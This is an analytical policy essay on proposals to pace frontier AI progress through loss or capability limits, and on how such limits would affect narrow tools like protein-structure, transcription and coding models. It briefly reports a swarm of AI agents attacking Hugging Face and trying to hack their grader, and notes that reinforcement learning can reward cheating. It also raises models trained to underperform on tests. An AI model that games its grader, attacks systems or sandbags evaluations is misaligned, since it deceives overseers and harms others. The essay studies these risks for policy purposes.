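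Direct rules are easier to apply than tests of narrowness because an inspector has to look for only one named skill, rather than show that a model lacks every skill but one. Specialists in the field can help to test for that skill, but testing can still be difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

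Many useful tools also belong to the dangerous fields. A company has to find the security flaws in its software before it can fix them, and a model that designs proteins to block a virus has to contain some information about the virus. Banning every tool that passes a test of dangerous skill would therefore eliminate some of the tools the policy was meant to protect. A rule could instead restrict who uses such a tool, require the developer to keep records, or require the developer to exclude the most dangerous data from training, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins.

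Even if direct regulation works, a government may still have reason to restrict general models. Regulating hacking, pathogen design and AI research wherever they occur would be enough if the list of dangerous fields were complete and a model couldn't quickly learn skills its developer had left out. But a general model may have harmful abilities that nobody has listed, and its broad training makes missing skills easier to add. AlphaFold has one known field, so a regulator can judge its dangers with far less guesswork.

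## What limits on general capability would do to narrow tools

In late 2026, the heads of the leading AI laboratories began to propose limits on how fast their strongest models should improve. The proposals target general models, so they would slow a narrow tool only if its progress depends on those models.

### The proposals

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta but no chief executives (DW11, *DW11's Shortform*, 2026).

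In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has become much better at building the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the internet.

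The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
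3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

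Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on November 30. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that it sets out five principles for legislation and warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

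Limiting the rate of progress requires a way to measure it. In the November essay that presents pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to go beyond the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay gives no level or date for the first limit.

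OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea at once. On November 30, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

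A limit could start to matter soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.70 to 0.68, and GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. OpenAI would get from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, but would take almost three years at the earlier pace.

### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but objected to using loss as a limit for three reasons: it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model, laboratories could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, as Lorica notes. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which may include cheating. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to reach their grader.

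A laboratory could game a limit based on loss quite simply. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.60, and the laboratory flattens the model's probabilities so that the correct token gets 0.45. The loss on that token rises from 0.51 to 0.80 nats, but the token is still the model's first choice. An inspector could undo this particular trick by adjusting the probabilities to find the lowest loss, but would have to know to look for it.

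Even honest laboratories would have to agree on the units for measuring loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a file equally well but the second splits it into a quarter more tokens, a loss of 0.76 per token for the first becomes 0.61 for the second, so only the second would be past a limit of 0.70. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard.

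In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that labs could raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that limiting only pretraining would not be enough.

Limiting a model's loss has an advantage over limiting its training computation. Better training methods weaken a fixed cap on computation but not a fixed limit on loss, because a model that reaches the loss limit with half the computation has still reached it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for roughly this reason.

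But progress also comes from methods other than better pretraining, such as letting models reason for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to these other methods. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 126 to 153. A loss limit set in 2023 at about GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

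### Ivanov's estimate

Ivanov's study of 19 open models gives a rough idea of how much progress a loss limit would leave. The models all reason before they answer, and they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. The fitted formula is

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t,$$

where the score is the model's result on Epoch AI's index, $\ell$ is the log-perplexity of its base model after a correction for how it divides text into tokens, and $t$ is its release date. The number $c$ is how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

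The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Dividing gives

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52,$$

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this proportion carried over to a world with a loss limit, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An improvement of 20 index points would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5, or anywhere from 2.0 to 4.3 years across the interval. Ivanov points out that half speed is still a slowdown, and might even be the right amount.

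Restricting the data to a single laboratory's models can change the result noticeably, although 52% stays within the error bars. The bigger problem is that none of these models came from a laboratory under a loss limit. A company that couldn't improve its predictor might put far more money into reinforcement learning and progress faster than 6.9 points a year, or it might get diminishing returns from reinforcement learning on the same base model and progress more slowly.

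Some open models may also have learned from the outputs of closed models with lower losses. If so, part of the 6.9 points came from better pretraining at another company, and a limit on everybody would remove that source. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed laboratories, and OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that the proportion can be much higher than half for years at a time.

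### Three systems under a loss limit

Consider how a law forbidding base models with a log-perplexity below 0.70 on an agreed collection of text would affect a protein-structure model, a transcription tool and a coding agent.

AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, not probabilities for words, so the law's limit on text loss would not apply to it. Its developers could make it larger, train it on new structures and release it as before. A protein language model such as ESMC does have a loss, but on amino acids, and that loss does not measure how well it predicts English or code. The law would affect both tools only indirectly, by slowing improvement in the general models that can write their code faster or run them in a design campaign, as Claude did in 2026. Designers could still use that version of Claude.

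The transcription tool is a small language model that a developer has tuned to turn recordings into text. How a limit would affect it depends largely on how the law defines the test. Without a recording, the model predicts text poorly and is far from the limit, but with one it can be almost certain of the next word. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of 98%, its loss is only 0.02 nats, far below that of the best frontier model. A sensible law would therefore test it on text alone, and the developer could keep improving it with more recordings. If the developer had planned to distil a better general model into it, the tool would lose some help with rare names and technical terms, but this would probably matter little for ordinary speech.

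A limit on general capability could set the coding agent back the most, because it runs on a frontier model and the company that sells it relies on each new base model to improve it. The existing agent would keep working, since its base model is above the limit. Its developers could continue reinforcement learning on programming tasks, improve the software around the model and let it work for longer, but they would no longer get a better base model every few months. Ivanov's figure suggests that the agent might improve about half as fast. That figure is a general average, though, and coding could improve faster because programs can check the results automatically.

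The choice of test text could accidentally make the law harsher on narrow coding tools than on general models. OpenAI measures its losses on code. A developer who trained a network only on code might get a very low loss on such a test, even if the network had learned nothing else. The formula that Luo and colleagues fitted to their code-only experiments gives a loss of about 0.27 for a model with only 3.8 billion weights. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.761, because they used different code and divided it into tokens differently, but it shows that a low loss on some collection of code doesn't require a frontier model.

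The law could avoid this by testing models on several kinds of text and applying only to models that fall below the limit on every kind. A code-only network would then be exempt because it predicts newspapers badly, and so would a network that had learned only how to attack computers.

Limits on general capability could help companies that make specialist models. o1-ioi, a model OpenAI tuned for programming contests, lost its advantage as soon as the more general o3 arrived. A company has little reason to build a specialist model if it expects a general one to overtake it within a year. If general models improved half as fast, the specialist would stay ahead longer and have more time to earn back its cost.

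### How separability changes the decision

Suppose that part of the yearly progress in a skill comes from better general ability, and the rest comes from training in that skill's own field. If general ability accounts for a share $s$ of the progress, and a limit slows the growth of general ability by a fraction $c$, then progress in the skill slows by

$$s \times c.$$

The next table uses made-up shares and a limit that halves general progress.

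| Assumption | Share for useful tools | Share for dangerous skills | Useful tools slow by | Dangerous skills slow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skills depend on general ability | 90% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| No skill depends on it much | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Mainly dangerous skills depend on it | 20% | 90% | 10% | 45% |
| Mainly useful tools depend on it | 90% | 20% | 45% | 10% |

If abilities are inseparable, a single limit on general capability would meaningfully slow progress in hacking and AI research, because a laboratory can't make a model much better at either without making it better overall. But the same limit would delay better tutors, translators and medical advisers by just as much, so its supporters have to argue that the extra safety is worth the delay.

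If abilities are separable, a limit on general capability would do little harm to narrow tools, since developers could keep improving them with data from each tool's field. The limit would also give less protection, because a laboratory or a criminal group could train a model in one dangerous skill while its general score stayed low. A government would then have to regulate dangerous fields directly.

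The first two rows assume that all skills are alike, but the evidence on protein structure and coding agents makes that doubtful. The case for pacing depends on whether dangerous skills rely on general ability more than useful tools do. Pacing looks best if few useful tools need frontier models but automated AI research does, and worst if the reverse is true.

Even if a model's abilities were inseparable, loss wouldn't be the right thing to limit. Reinforcement learning may strengthen a general ability, and models would then get better at everything together while their loss stayed the same. A limit on a capability index would catch this progress, as long as laboratories didn't train their models to underperform on the tests.

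An index has the opposite weakness, because it can underrate specialists. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6 on Epoch AI's index, while Meta's general LLaMA-33B, a model of about the same size released eight months earlier, scores 106.9. A regulator who looked only at the index would have thought DeepSeek Coder much less capable, and would make the same mistake about a specialist in something more dangerous. The risk is real because a model can have strong specialist skills without a high general score, as DeepSeek Coder does in programming.

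### Whether a limit would slow AI research

Amodei's first reason for pacing is automated AI research, which is harder to place in the table than protein structure or office work. It involves programming and mathematics, but also choosing which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is wrong.

Programs can score much of this work, for example by measuring whether a code change makes training run faster or whether a new training method lowers the loss of a small test model. Reinforcement learning could therefore reward an agent for improving AI systems, and this need not lower the agent's own pretraining loss. A laboratory under a loss limit would have a strong reason to try this, since better research agents would be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

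The parts of research that need judgement may depend more on general ability. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, general models did worse at judgement than at clearly defined tasks. If judgement comes mainly from better pretraining, a loss limit would keep people in charge of choosing and interpreting experiments for longer. If it comes from practice on research tasks, the limit would do little to slow automated research.

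A limit on finished models also lets unused progress accumulate. Stein-Perlman argues that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms during the slowdown. Lorica reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that laboratories could spend the time finding better ways to train. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. After two years, a laboratory could get nine times as much from the same chips. It could use that whole gain as soon as the limit rose or somebody broke the agreement, so the jump in capability would come later but be larger.

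Stein-Perlman therefore wants to limit AI research itself, and prefers caps on computation or deployment lags, which delay a company's use of a new model. With a six-month lag, users of a coding agent would always be six months behind, but the agent would improve at the normal rate. If that rate were 13.3 index points a year, the gap would stay at about 7 points. Under a loss limit that cut progress to 6.9 points a year, the gap would reach 19 points after three years and keep growing. A lag would slow automated research only if it also applied to models that a laboratory uses internally.

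A cap on the computation that companies use for AI research would probably do the least harm to narrow tools, as long as it exempted ordinary product development. Westover and Sheffield expect that this exemption would give companies a reason to describe research as product development. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help detect this, because with an employee's access they could see what a training run is for, while outsiders can see only how much computation it used.

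### Benefits from models that already exist

A slowdown would do less harm if people were still learning to use the models they already have. *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, uses the term "capability overhang" for the difference between what models can do and what people get out of them. It treats this as one of several gaps that rapid improvement has opened.

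Thompson's best example is Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks it was so useful for programming in late 2025 because of changes to Claude Code, the software that gives it files, tools and instructions, rather than because of the model itself. Improvements like these don't lower a model's pretraining loss, so they could continue under a limit. Work on connecting a general model to narrow tools, which made up much of Claude's protein-design campaign, could continue too.

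Existing abilities also get cheaper. GPT-5.3 Codex led Epoch AI's index in February 2026 with a score of 156.2. By July, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, had matched it. A limit on the most capable models wouldn't stop developers from making February's best performance affordable to many more people. Amodei expects that even with pacing, "progress will still seem fast". *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is more optimistic and claims that slower AI development would be smoother, and therefore faster overall.

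These arguments are strongest for work that current models can already do. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Better software around the model might let it complete some of them, but others probably need a better model, which a slowdown would delay.

Delay could do the most harm in medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, delaying its cure by a year would lead to about 100,000 more deaths. How much pacing would delay a cure depends on what is holding the cure back. If researchers need a better protein-structure model, a limit on text loss wouldn't slow them down. If they are waiting for clinical trials, faster AI would save little time. But if they need a system that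 can connect findings from genetics, chemistry and patients' records, they may need the kind of general model that the limit would delay.

### Commercial motives

Thompson believes Amodei is sincere about safety, but observes that pacing would also ease business problems that rapid improvement has caused for the frontier laboratories. For example, when a new model replaces the last one every few months, a company has little time to earn back what it spent, and customers have a reason to wait before building anything on it.

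Politicians and commentators have been wary too. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and says that his proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. He also argues that coordinated pacing would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Protecting that advantage may be necessary to get companies to agree, but critics would also expect companies to want it.

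The details of a limit could favour one company over another. An uncorrected limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic before OpenAI, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose it and OpenAI to support it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

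Some evidence points away from self-interest. By publishing its losses, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, which Pachocki acknowledges and Mowshowitz considers a real disadvantage. A fixed limit would also hurt the leading companies in one important way, because those behind them could keep improving until they reached it. The leaders would then have to compete on price and product quality, and would probably face more competition from specialists.

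Whatever the companies' motives, outsiders can check Kaplan's point that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model at the same loss, as Ivanov did with open models. It is harder to check whether a laboratory has reported its losses honestly or kept to a limit in private. A small company with a narrow tool would have much less to report if the rules exempted it from the inspections meant for frontier laboratories. Otherwise, the cost of complying could drive it out of business and leave its customers with the general models that the limit was supposed to restrain.
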